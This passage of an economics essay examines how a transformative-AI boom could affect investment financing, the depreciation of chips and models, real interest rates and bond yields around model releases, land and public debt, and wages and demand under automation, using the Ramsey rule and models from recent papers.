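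The technology companies used to pay for their data centres mostly out of their own profits, but they now have much less cash to spare. For the four companies that Fitzgerald follows, free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell to 62 billion dollars over the past year from 209 billion the year before. It was negative in the third quarter for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, so further increases in spending will depend more on lenders and investors. Alphabet alone has committed to 924 billion dollars of future purchases.

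None of this proves how much of the weakness elsewhere AI caused, because high mortgage rates would hurt home building whatever caused them. But the pattern looks more like the first column of alternatives in the table, with help from abroad, than like households saving to fund data centres.

### How quickly AI capital loses its value

Gross investment is total spending on capital, and net investment is what remains after replacing capital that has worn out or become obsolete. The difference is unusually large for AI because AI capital loses value quickly. Suppose a country spent 10 percent of GDP a year on capital and GDP didn't grow. If it bought ordinary capital that loses 7 percent of its value annually, the stock would eventually level off at 143 percent of GDP. If it bought AI capital that loses 25 percent, the stock would level off at 40 percent of GDP. In both cases, all spending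 after that point would go on replacement.

Companies assume slower depreciation than this. Alphabet says servers and networking equipment, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure, generally last 6 years. The rest goes on data centres, parts of which last 7 years and others up to 40. Rental prices for a chip can also hold up for years when AI improves, as they have for Nvidia's H100.

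Faster progress could shorten the useful life of AI capital. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, with a required return of 15 percent, raising depreciation from 25 to 50 percent a year more than halves the stock of AI capital worth owning. But companies would have to replace that stock twice as fast, so they would spend nearly as much each year as before. A superintelligence that kept inventing better chips could therefore absorb a great deal of investment while the value of the stock hardly grew.

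Overinvestment is also more costly when equipment has a short useful life. American railways grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. They later abandoned about 63 percent of it, but only after decades of use. If AI investment stopped, chips that lose 25 percent of their value a year would be worth half as much in under two and a half years. Surplus chips would therefore lose much of their value if demand took years to catch up, although buildings and power connections would remain useful for longer.

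A trained model doesn't wear out, but its owner can still lose most of the income from it within months. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between AI models. Among 62 models that were near the frontier when they appeared, the typical one lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and 96 percent within a year. Rivals' newer models took about four fifths of the lost share, and price competition explained almost none of the loss.

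National statisticians usually write off software over three to five years, at 33 to 55 percent a year, which is far too slow for AI models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that net investment in individual models is only a seventh to a quarter of gross investment. Some development spending holds its value longer, because a company uses what it learned from one model to build the next. They estimate that this knowledge loses about 40 to 50 percent of its value a year.

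The 96 percent figure measures share of a market, and that market grew about twelvefold in a typical model's first year. Models still on sale after a year earned only about 8 percent less than at the start. OpenRouter's customers also switch models more readily than a large company that has built its systems around one. How quickly models lose share depends on the type of work. They lost half their share of programming in nine weeks, but their share of translation didn't decline, perhaps because older models were already good enough.

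When a model loses value to its owner, society loses less, because customers leave for something better and the old model still works. Zhang and colleagues even calculate that developers invest too little, since the business they take from one another is worth less than the value they give customers for free. This result assumes a simple pattern of demand and no strategic pricing, but it still weakens the argument that a race between AI companies must lead to too much investment.

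### Factories that build more factories

Today, every additional data centre needs electricians, engineers and construction crews. If robots could do their work, AI investment would no longer take those workers away from housing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes an "industrial explosion", in which robots mine materials, make parts, assemble more robots and build the factories and power stations the robots need. The essay suggests that industrial output could then double every few years, or even every few months.

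Suppose an automated industrial complex worth $500 billion can build $500 billion of new factories and robots a year, after replacing worn-out parts. If it uses everything it makes to expand, it is worth $16 trillion after five years. If it uses half and sells half, it is worth $3.8 trillion after five years and sells $1.9 trillion of goods a year. Building the first complex takes resources from the rest of the economy. After that, the complex can pay for its own expansion and still supply other buyers, so crowding out would be worst at the beginning.

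*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a fairly gradual start because the first robots would still need human builders. Robots are also expensive and clumsy, but the paper predicts that better AI will improve their control and mass production will reduce their cost. The price of solar panels has fallen about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number produced. If robot prices followed the same pattern, a 100,000-fold increase in cumulative production would make robots about 97.5 percent cheaper.

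These doubling times are for physical production, and GDP could grow more slowly if the things robots make became cheap. A supply bottleneck, such as a bearing factory that can raise output by only 10 percent a year, would also slow robot production until the machines could make the bearing or do without it.

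## What happens to interest rates and asset prices?

Companies that want to build far more data centres need to borrow money or sell shares. The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, is what lenders earn for waiting. Standard theory predicts that it would rise a lot if people expected explosive growth. Economists have therefore searched the bond market for signs of what investors believe about AI, and their findings are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the theory.

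### The Ramsey rule

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest rates to get them to lend. Frank Ramsey put this into a formula in the 1920s. Suppose someone consumes *c* this year and *c*(1 + *g*) next year, and an extra dollar matters less to people the more they already consume. Economists usually write the value of that dollar as *c*<sup>−γ</sup>, so it falls by about γ percent when consumption rises 1 percent. The higher γ is, the more people want to keep their consumption steady over time. People are also impatient, and value next year's consumption a fraction ρ less simply because it comes later.

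A dollar saved becomes 1 + *r* dollars next year. People are content with their saving when a dollar spent now is worth as much to them as a dollar saved:

$$c^{-\gamma} = \frac{1+r}{1+\rho}\,\big[c\,(1+g)\big]^{-\gamma}$$

Cancelling *c*<sup>−γ</sup> leaves 1 + *r* = (1 + ρ)(1 + *g*)<sup>γ</sup>. If growth and interest compound continuously, this becomes the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \gamma g$$

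The real interest rate equals impatience plus consumption growth times γ, the strength of people's desire to smooth consumption. With impatience of 1 percent and γ = 2, the rate is 5 percent when consumption grows 2 percent a year and 41 percent when it grows 20 percent.

The rule also limits how fast an economy of self-building machines would grow. In the earlier example, each 100 dollars of capital yielded 40 dollars of output a year and lost 5 dollars of value, so savers could earn 35 percent. With γ = 2, they would save 55 percent of output and the economy would grow 17 percent a year. With γ = 1, they would save nearly all output and the economy would grow 34 percent a year.

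Fear of extinction would raise interest rates too. If people thought AI had a 3 percent chance each year of killing everyone, they would discount the future by about 3 percentage points more per year, and the real interest rate would rise by about the same amount.

### Why share prices could go either way

A share is worth what its future dividends are worth today. If dividends grow at the same rate as the economy for ever, the price is 1/(*r* − *g*) times the yearly dividend. Putting in the Ramsey rule gives

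$$\frac{P}{D} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\gamma - 1)\,g}$$

With impatience still at 1 percent:

| Desire to smooth consumption (γ) | Growth | Real interest rate | Share price, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 100 |
| 1 | 20% | 21% | 100 |
| 2 | 2% | 5% | 33 |
| 2 | 20% | 41% | 5 |

When γ is 1, faster growth raises dividend growth and the discount rate by the same amount, so share prices don't change. When γ is 2, the discount rate rises by more, so share prices fall. News of permanent 20 percent growth would cut them by 86 percent, and they would take about eleven years of that growth to recover. Even if the boom lasted only ten years, the price would drop to about 8 times the dividend. When γ is below 1, faster growth raises share prices.

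Economists disagree about which case is right. According to *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?*, macroeconomists tend to think interest rates rise faster than growth, and finance professors tend to think the opposite.

Share prices are a poor gauge of what investors expect from AI for other reasons too. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that the company that builds a transformative system might be nationalised or might not be publicly listed. Extinction would also make every share worthless, so hope and fear about AI move share prices in opposite directions. In the Ramsey rule both raise interest rates, so Chow and colleagues prefer to look at bonds.

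### Does the bond market expect explosive growth?

To check whether growth and real interest rates move together, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose yields show real rates directly because their payments rise with prices. They also used ordinary bonds from a wider group of countries, subtracting professional forecasters' inflation predictions from their yields. Their survey data cover up to 89 countries.

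When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast for a country by one point, its real rate rose by about half a point on average. The link is consistently positive, but changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the changes in rates. At half a point per point, real rates would still rise by nine or ten points if expected growth went from 2 to 20 percent. The estimate would also imply a γ of about a half, low enough for share prices to rise. But noise in the data probably pulls the estimate down, and Chow and colleagues don't put much weight on the exact number.

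Real interest rates are far below what explosive growth would imply. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said the American 30-year real rate was 2.75 percent at the end of March 2026. That was the highest in more than 20 years, but within the normal historical range. In the January 2023 post that introduced the argument, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In 2026 Halperin made a narrower claim, that real rates are evidence against 30 percent growth within the next decade or two but can't be used to distinguish 5 percent growth from 3 percent.

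They can't rule out a modest chance of explosive growth either. Suppose γ is 1, and that growth will be 2 percent for twenty years and then either stay there or jump to 20 percent for ten years. The Ramsey logic gives these 30-year real rates:

| Chance that investors give to the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 9.0% |

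A 10 percent chance of explosive growth barely changes the interest rate, because savers buy bonds mainly for the future in which the boom doesn't come and they need the money. So the evidence strongly suggests that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but we can infer much less from it about whether they think it's possible.

Investors could also be wrong. Anyone sure of the boom could borrow for 30 years at today's rates and expect to gain. But the payoff might take decades, and few investors can hold an unpopular bet for that long.

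### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, found that bond yields fall when a strong new AI model is released. Yields should rise if good news about AI raises expected growth. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation.

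Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how forecasts of general AI changed on the prediction site Metaculus. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner, but did not change by a statistically significant amount around the other 13. Neither the S&P 500 share index nor Nvidia's share price responded clearly to either group of releases.

With only 30 dates, many of them close together, the results could be due to chance. To check this, Andrews and Farboodi compared them with results from thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. After allowing for having tested many bonds, they find that the fall for all releases together is statistically significant over three weeks either side of the release but not over six. The result for the 17 "faster" releases is stronger and holds over both periods in this test.

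Taken literally, the Ramsey logic implies that each release made investors expect slower growth. With γ = 2, the average release would have lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, and all 30 releases together would have lowered it by about 1.5 points. That would remove most of America's normal growth per person, and it is hard to believe that investors expected this while investing heavily in AI. Alternatively, each release could have made investors less worried about extinction, or less hopeful of a world where nothing is scarce.

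Andrews and Farboodi report that a later paper, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), also found that yields fell around releases of closed models, but that they rose around releases of models anyone can download and run. One possible reason is that investors expect the gains from open models to reach more people.

Many estimates of the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in the natural rate in the three days around each AI release and found that it fell by 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points in total. News about government deficits explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

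AI may still have raised rates, because release dates capture news about what models can do, while much of the news about spending on data centres comes out in company results and contracts. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, describes a growing consensus that this spending will raise the natural rate. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, has raised his estimate of that rate slightly because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue instead that AI holds down costs and lets the central bank keep rates lower.

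### Why safe rates might stay low

The simple Ramsey rule leaves out risk. If growth varies unpredictably from year to year with variance *V*, the rule becomes

$$r = \rho + \gamma g - \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma^2 V$$

because people save more when they are unsure of the future. Ordinary ups and downs would not be enough to hide explosive growth. With γ = 2, cancelling the effect of going from 2 to 20 percent growth would take a typical yearly swing of about 42 percentage points. Uncertainty about whether the boom will happen at all matters far more, as in the table of 30-year rates.

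Wachter and Wachter get a similar result from their model of AI investment, in which productivity may or may not jump again. Expected long-run growth is about 7 percent a year, but the safe real rate rises by only about half a point. With γ set at 1, as in their calculation, the simple rule would raise the safe rate by 5 points when growth rises from 2 percent to 7. The equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, rises by about 3 points. In this model, AI makes safe bonds more attractive as protection against disappointment.

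Inequality could weaken the link further. The growth rate in the Ramsey rule is the growth of bond buyers' consumption, which may not rise with the economy. If they expected AI to take their jobs and their consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, the rule with γ = 2 would give a real rate of minus 1 percent, however fast national output grew. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model of this kind, and Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reprints the abstract. In the model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the people who get rich from owning risky assets don't set the price of safe bonds. The safe rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium rises from 6 percent to more than 20.

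New goods and envy could also keep rates low. If AI keeps inventing things that people badly want, an extra dollar may be worth as much to a rich person in 2050 as to a poorer one today. And if people care only about how much they have compared with others, growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't make them feel any richer. In both cases people would keep saving despite expecting rapid growth. Chow and colleagues accept both exceptions, but reply that rates would still rise if people feared extinction or cared even partly about their own consumption.

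These objections make low real rates weaker evidence against explosive growth than they first appeared. But low rates still aren't evidence for it, because we would expect the same rates if investors foresaw nothing unusual.

### Caballero's model

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, argues that AI could raise interest rates during the boom and leave them lower afterwards. The reason is that rich people save a larger share of their income. In the model, capital owners value wealth for its own sake, and in the long run they accept a real return of

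$$R = \frac{\rho}{1+\theta W}$$

where *W* is their wealth and θ is how strongly they want to hold it. If ρ is 5 percent, they require close to 5 percent when they have little wealth, but only 2.5 percent once θ*W* reaches 1. AI shifts income from workers to these owners, who then save more and accept lower returns.

The return on capital normally falls as capital accumulates, which would stop owners from accumulating much more. But while AI is taking over workers' tasks, each new machine also adds to the supply of labour, so the return stays level. The economy can therefore settle either in a state with scarce capital and little AI, or in one with abundant capital, rich owners and a low interest rate. The economy can sustain the high-capital state if its capital is above a threshold between the two, but capital tends to shrink back if it is below that threshold.

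The economy can move from the first state to the second if investors overestimate the return on AI capital. Investors who judge returns correctly would never cause this move, because the share prices that would justify so much building make sense only once the capital exists. When investors overestimate the return, share prices rise, companies build more, and competition for resources pushes up interest rates. The optimism then fades as evidence comes in. Caballero assumes it shrinks in proportion to 1/(1 + *ht*), where *t* is time in years and *h* is how quickly investors learn at the start. If *h* is 0.25, half the overestimate is gone after four years and two thirds after eight.

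If the economy passes the threshold before investors have learned too much, share prices fall but the capital remains. If investors learn too soon, investment collapses and the economy returns to where it began. Investors who bought at the peak lose money in both cases. Caballero quotes Keynes, who wrote in 1931 that the building of the late 1920s had "enormously enriched" the world, even though some of it was ill-judged.

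Caballero interprets the fall in yields around model releases as support for this account, since faster AI progress would eventually make owners richer and lower rates. This explanation works only if investors look past the initial years of higher rates, which is more plausible for 30-year bonds than for 2-year bonds. Short-maturity yields also fell around the "faster" releases, which fits the explanation less well.

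The model's numbers are illustrative and don't measure how close the world economy is to any threshold. AI capital is also "lasting" only if its owners find it worth replacing, because chips lose their value quickly.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

Shares tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. A large fall can happen without investors giving up on AI. When a share trades at 33 times its dividend, the gap between the return investors require and the growth they expect is 3 percentage points. If the gap widens to 4, the price falls by a quarter. Slightly slower expected profit growth would widen it that much, but so would a slightly higher interest rate or a little more fear of risk. Part of the fall may therefore have had little to do with AI's prospects.

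Investors may also have changed their minds about who will profit. If competition forces AI companies to pass their savings on to customers, AI can transform the economy while those companies earn little. If Caballero is right, asset prices can be too high even when the technology works as promised.

The fall shows that investors had been paying for very good results and became less willing to do so. It could also change the outcome by making it harder for companies to raise money. *AI and the global economy*, from the Bank for International Settlements, a bank owned by central banks, describes the investment surge as increasingly financed by debt. Companies that depend on lenders and shareholders to fund their next data centre have to slow down when those investors pull back, which is how a boom fails in Caballero's model.

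### Land

Chow and colleagues say the value of land could soar if AI can replace workers but not land. But high interest rates would reduce what buyers are willing to pay for land, because they make rents that arrive far in the future worth less today.

The formula for shares also applies to land, with rent in place of dividends. Suppose γ is 2 and growth rises from 2 to 20 percent. If rents grow as fast as the economy, the price of land falls from 33 times its yearly rent to 5 times, just as it does for shares. To keep it at 33 times, rents would have to grow by 38 percent a year, which can't last long because they would soon exceed national income. If γ were 1, land would stay at 100 times its yearly rent as long as rents grew as fast as output. But if new building techniques held rent growth to 10 percent, the price would fall to 9 times rent.

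Most people buy land with borrowed money, so a rise in interest rates could hurt them. *What if AI made the world's economic growth explode?* gives the example of refinancing a mortgage at 30 percent. Interest on a $300,000 loan would then be $90,000 a year. A borrower who had fixed a low rate for 30 years would benefit greatly, at the lender's expense.

### Public debt

Governments are among the largest borrowers, and growth affects them in two ways. It makes existing debt smaller compared with the economy, but it can also make new borrowing more expensive. To keep debt at a constant share *b* of GDP, a government needs a primary surplus, its revenue minus all spending except interest, of

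$$\text{surplus} = (r - g)\,b$$

as a share of GDP. Take a country whose debt equals one year's GDP, with growth of 20 percent. If γ is 1, the interest rate is 21 percent and a surplus of 1 percent of GDP is enough. If γ is 2, the rate is 41 percent and the government needs a surplus of 21 percent of GDP, which no large democracy could easily sustain. If γ is a half, growth exceeds the interest rate and the government could run a deficit of 9 percent of GDP for ever.

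Governments would keep paying the old rates on fixed-rate debt until it matured. If the whole debt carried a fixed real rate of 2 percent and the rest of the budget balanced, five years of 20 percent growth would shrink it from 100 to 44 percent of GDP. Governments with short-term debt would have to pay the higher rates much sooner.

A more modest rise in growth would probably improve the outlook for American debt. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, start from official budget projections, in which debt rises from about 100 percent of GDP to 172 percent by 2055. If growth is half a percentage point higher each year, debt reaches only about 124 percent, even though they let real interest rates rise with growth. Growth helps because tax revenue rises slightly faster than the economy, while much spending, such as health care for the old, depends on how many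 people qualify.

Another proposed explanation for the fall in yields around model releases is that investors expect faster growth and so consider government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against an American default but found no consistent change, which counts somewhat against the idea.

Congress could also use the extra revenue to cut taxes. Kung and colleagues note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late-1990s boom within a few years. The extra revenue would also be smaller if AI moved income from wages to lightly taxed profits.

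Countries that miss the boom could be worst off, because investors can move their money to wherever it earns most. Silicon Continent's *r without g* warns that indebted countries could get the higher interest rates without the growth. Suppose a government owes 130 percent of GDP, its economy grows 1 percent a year and it pays a real interest rate of 2 percent. It needs a primary surplus of 1.3 percent of GDP to keep its debt ratio stable. If AI investment elsewhere pushes the rate to 4 percent, the required surplus rises to 3.9 percent, and the government has to raise taxes or cut spending even though its economy is growing no faster.

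## What happens to wages, and who buys the output?

Most households live mainly on wages, so an AI boom that makes capital more valuable does little for them unless they own some capital. In most models of full automation, labour's share of income falls towards zero, though wages could still rise if output grows fast enough.

### What an hour of work is worth when compute can replace it

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that some finite amount of compute can do every kind of work, and that the world's supply of compute keeps growing without limit. (For physical jobs, "compute" also includes the energy to do them.) The economy then gets

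$$X_i = L_i + \frac{Q_i}{c_i}$$

of each kind of work *i*, where *L<sub>i</sub>* is the hours people spend on it, *Q<sub>i</sub>* is the compute that firms devote to it and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the compute that replaces one human hour.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount or price of that work does too. Likely examples are producing energy, feeding people, moving goods and doing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays moderate. Restrepo suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

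Firms eventually automate all bottleneck work. Suppose electrical repair is a bottleneck that only people do, while compute does everything else. As compute grows, the economy produces more of everything except electrical repairs, so the price of repairs rises. Replacing an electrician takes a large but finite amount of compute, so at some point hiring one costs more than the compute would, and firms automate the repair.

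This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which explains why trading partners gain by specialising even if one is better at everything. By that principle, people might keep some essential jobs while AI did the rest. But when a huge country trades with a tiny one, the huge country usually has to make both goods, because the tiny one can't supply enough. The huge country's costs then set the prices, as the cost of compute would set the price of electrical repairs.

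Once compute does some of a worker's job, an extra hour from that worker saves *c* units of compute. The wage is therefore

$$w = p\,c$$

where *p* is the price of a unit of compute. A firm won't pay more than this, because it could rent the compute instead. People may keep supplementary work for themselves, but only because they do it for less than the compute would cost.

To put numbers on this ceiling, assume that hardware performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second rents for 2 dollars an hour. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>, and Erdil and Besiroglu used 10<sup>15</sup>. The last two columns assume that rents fall in line with the 49 percent yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured:

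| Operations a second needed to replace the worker | Highest hourly wage now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>15</sup> | $2 | $0.27 | $0.04 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | $20 | $2.70 | $0.37 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | $200 | $27 | $3.70 |
| 10<sup>18</sup> | $2,000 | $272 | $37 |

An accountant's wage of 40 dollars an hour is still below the ceiling in the bottom two rows but already above it in the top two. Better software would lower the ceiling further, and a shortage of chips would raise it. The ceiling also differs between jobs. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, points out that handling objects takes far more computation than reasoning does, so a plumber may have a much higher ceiling than an accountant.

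The labour share can't exceed the fraction of all computing, human and artificial, that people supply. If AI could do all work, and Trammell and Korinek's 10 million virtual researchers kept doubling every ten months, computers would match 4 billion workers in about seven years. The labour share would then be at most half, and ten doublings later it would be at most 0.1 percent.

### Would lower wages buy less?

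Prices would fall along with wages, so a worker earning 3.70 dollars an hour would not necessarily be poor. Suppose a chair takes one hour of work and nothing else. If a worker earns 30 dollars an hour, the chair costs 30 dollars. If AI can do the same hour of work for 3 dollars, the wage and the price of the chair both fall to 3 dollars, so an hour's work still buys one chair.

Restrepo generalises this into a proof that total wages in an AGI economy are at least as high as before AGI. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. In a competitive economy they would move if they earned less outside the zone, so their wages outside can't be lower.

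The proof assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If the chair also needs 10 dollars' worth of land and energy, it costs 40 dollars before AGI and 13 dollars afterwards. An hour's wage then buys three quarters of a chair before AGI and less than a quarter afterwards. Restrepo accepts this exception but expects it to be limited, because AGI would also help expand the supply of energy and usable land. Total income from wages and land would still not fall, but that helps workers only if they own land.

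Equipment such as vans and buildings causes a similar problem. Workers today are productive partly because they have so much of it. Workers in an AI-free zone would have to pay as much for it as AI companies would, so the proof doesn't guarantee them today's wages.

Wages could grow again if AI does research. In the version of Restrepo's model that includes science, new technology makes people and compute equally more productive. If compute grows 30 percent a year and ideas get harder to find at about the rate Bloom measured, technology grows about 10 percent a year and output about 40 percent. Wages then double every seven years, while the labour share halves in a little over two years. This assumes that the amount of compute AI needs to replace a worker has stopped falling.

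### The race between automation and capital

Wages may also rise for a long time before AGI and then collapse. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a threshold, which rises each year. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, and one unit of capital can do as much of an automated task as one worker. Labour stays scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

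$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten machines per worker, labour is scarce until machines can do about 91 percent of tasks. Beyond that, there are too many workers for the tasks that only people can do. Some of them have to compete with machines, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns.

Wages can fall suddenly, so early gains from automation do not mean that workers will keep benefiting. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, wages rise almost sevenfold as machines take over the first 82 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent by the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks.

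Building more machines postpones the fall, because it makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, and on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity:

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No maximum; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise roughly in line with output, about 2% a year |
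| AGI in 20 years | Machines reach the maximum after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines reach the maximum after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many easy tasks, with a long tail of very hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Under the values assumed in these simulations, the collapse leaves wages 64 percent below their starting level. Meanwhile, output in the 20-year scenario grows 18 percent a year in the long run.

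If tasks have no maximum complexity, faster automation raises long-run wage growth up to a point. Wage growth peaks at 18 percent a year when machines take over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. When machines take over 15 percent a year, wages grow by only 6 percent, and at automation rates above 18 percent, wages end up at the level of a machine's earnings. The exact rates depend on an assumed return on capital that is very high by today's standards, but the rise and fall in wage growth doesn't depend on that assumption.

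A government could therefore raise wages by slowing automation. In the 20-year scenario, a planner who cares only about wages starts doing this in year 14. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it gives up nearly all the output it could have had. Reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, would have a similar effect on wages if there were enough of these jobs.

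Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages because they limit how many machines are worth building. If 10 percent of income goes to these resources, wages in the business-as-usual scenario peak after about ten years, even though there are always tasks left for people to do. Automated research pushes wages up, as it does in Restrepo's model, and can make them recover after a collapse.

### The last people machines can't replace

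Wages could differ enormously between workers, which an average wouldn't show. Suppose 100 workers share 60 percent of an output of 1,000, so each earns 6. AI then raises output to 10,000, and the tasks it still can't do bring in 10 percent of that. If only ten of the workers can do those tasks, each of them earns 100, while the other 90 earn no more than it costs to replace them with a machine.

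When Korinek and Suh give workers different skill levels, an ever smaller group does all the remaining human tasks as machines improve, and its pay keeps rising. Most people stay in that group only temporarily. In Restrepo's model, someone whose last task becomes automatable loses the whole wage premium at once if compute is plentiful enough to take over the work. If compute is scarce, firms automate the task only after the wage has reached the cost of replacing the worker, so the wage doesn't drop suddenly.

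Jobs may disappear more slowly than tasks because most jobs combine several. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) assumes that a job needs a person as long as at least one of its core tasks does. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks, picked at random, 65 percent of jobs with ten core tasks still need someone. At 99 percent, fewer than 10 percent do. As AI takes over the last tasks, total wages can shrink while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. Average pay could therefore look healthy while most people were losing their work.

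Bara argues that the last human tasks may never disappear. If some essential physical work is impossible to automate, labour keeps a constant share of income in Cobb–Douglas production, however much compute there is. But if automating it is possible but very expensive, labour's share falls to zero. In Bara's example, machines take over the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92. I find a long delay more plausible than impossibility, since human bodies already do this work with modest energy.

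### American white-collar jobs so far

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a study described in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from companies hiring fewer people, not from layoffs, so it hardly shows in the unemployment rate.

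AI is only one possible cause. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) dates the decline in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, and attributes it partly to overhiring during the pandemic. ChatGPT had only just come out, so AI can hardly have started the decline. But output in these industries has kept growing with fewer workers, as we would expect if AI were now contributing.

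The clearest evidence concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to other occupations, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms. Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs, and pay changed much less than employment. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work instead of helping them with it.

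Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found almost the reverse. In occupations where people use AI heavily, real wages grew more slowly after 2023, with low earners losing the most, but employment did not measurably change. They looked at whole occupations, where a fall in employment among the youngest workers may be too small to notice. That could explain why the two studies differ on employment, but not why they differ on pay. Neither study found anything like a wage collapse, and both use data that end in 2025, before the strongest AI agents appeared.

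### If workers earn nothing, who buys the output?

Imas tells a parable about an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. The workers catch fish and pick coconuts for wages, which they spend on the same goods. When machines take over the fishing, the workers all pick coconuts and may be better off, because fish gets cheaper. Then machines take over the coconut picking too. The workers now have no income, and each owner wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 items, but the owners buy only 200, so the economy shrinks.

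Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, turns the parable into a model where firms produce only what people buy. Output is

$$Y = \frac{C_0}{1-m}$$

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is spending that doesn't depend on income and *m* is the fraction of each extra dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. With a labour share of 60 percent, *m* is 0.62. If *C*<sub>0</sub> is 38, output is 100. AGI then cuts the labour share to 5 percent, which lowers *m* to 0.235. Lower prices raise *C*<sub>0</sub>, but only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to 52.

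This result depends heavily on people buying only a little more when prices fall. If *C*<sub>0</sub> doubled to about 77, output wouldn't fall at all. The model also leaves out investment, which matters even more.

The standard reply is that the income that owners save still gets spent. If an owner earns 100 dollars and consumes 20, the other 80 goes into shares, bonds or a bank, and companies use it to buy machines, which are also output. When people want to save more than companies want to invest, interest rates fall until the two match. The island's owners could stop buying fish and use their machines to build more machines, or a telescope.

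The reply fails if interest rates can't fall far enough. People can hold cash, so banks can't charge savers much for keeping their money. If the lowest possible interest rate is zero and people expect 2 percent inflation, the real rate can't go below minus 2 percent. Companies that expect few customers may not want to invest all the savings even at that rate. In Imas's version with investment, keeping output at 100 would require investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than half. Companies don't invest that much, so output falls to about 37 and the capital stock shrinks with it.

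This trap fits poorly with the models of explosive growth, in which machines that replace workers are so profitable that interest rates are high. A shortage of good investments seems more likely if AI takes over office work but can't yet build factories, or after a building boom has ended. Governments could also respond by giving people money to spend, which needn't cause much inflation when so many machines are idle.

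Imas thinks AGI will probably not shrink the economy, because workers would lose income gradually, rich people would find new things to spend money on, such as living longer, and governments would probably respond. Weak demand might still slow growth, and people without wages could suffer badly even while GDP rose.

### When there is too little saving

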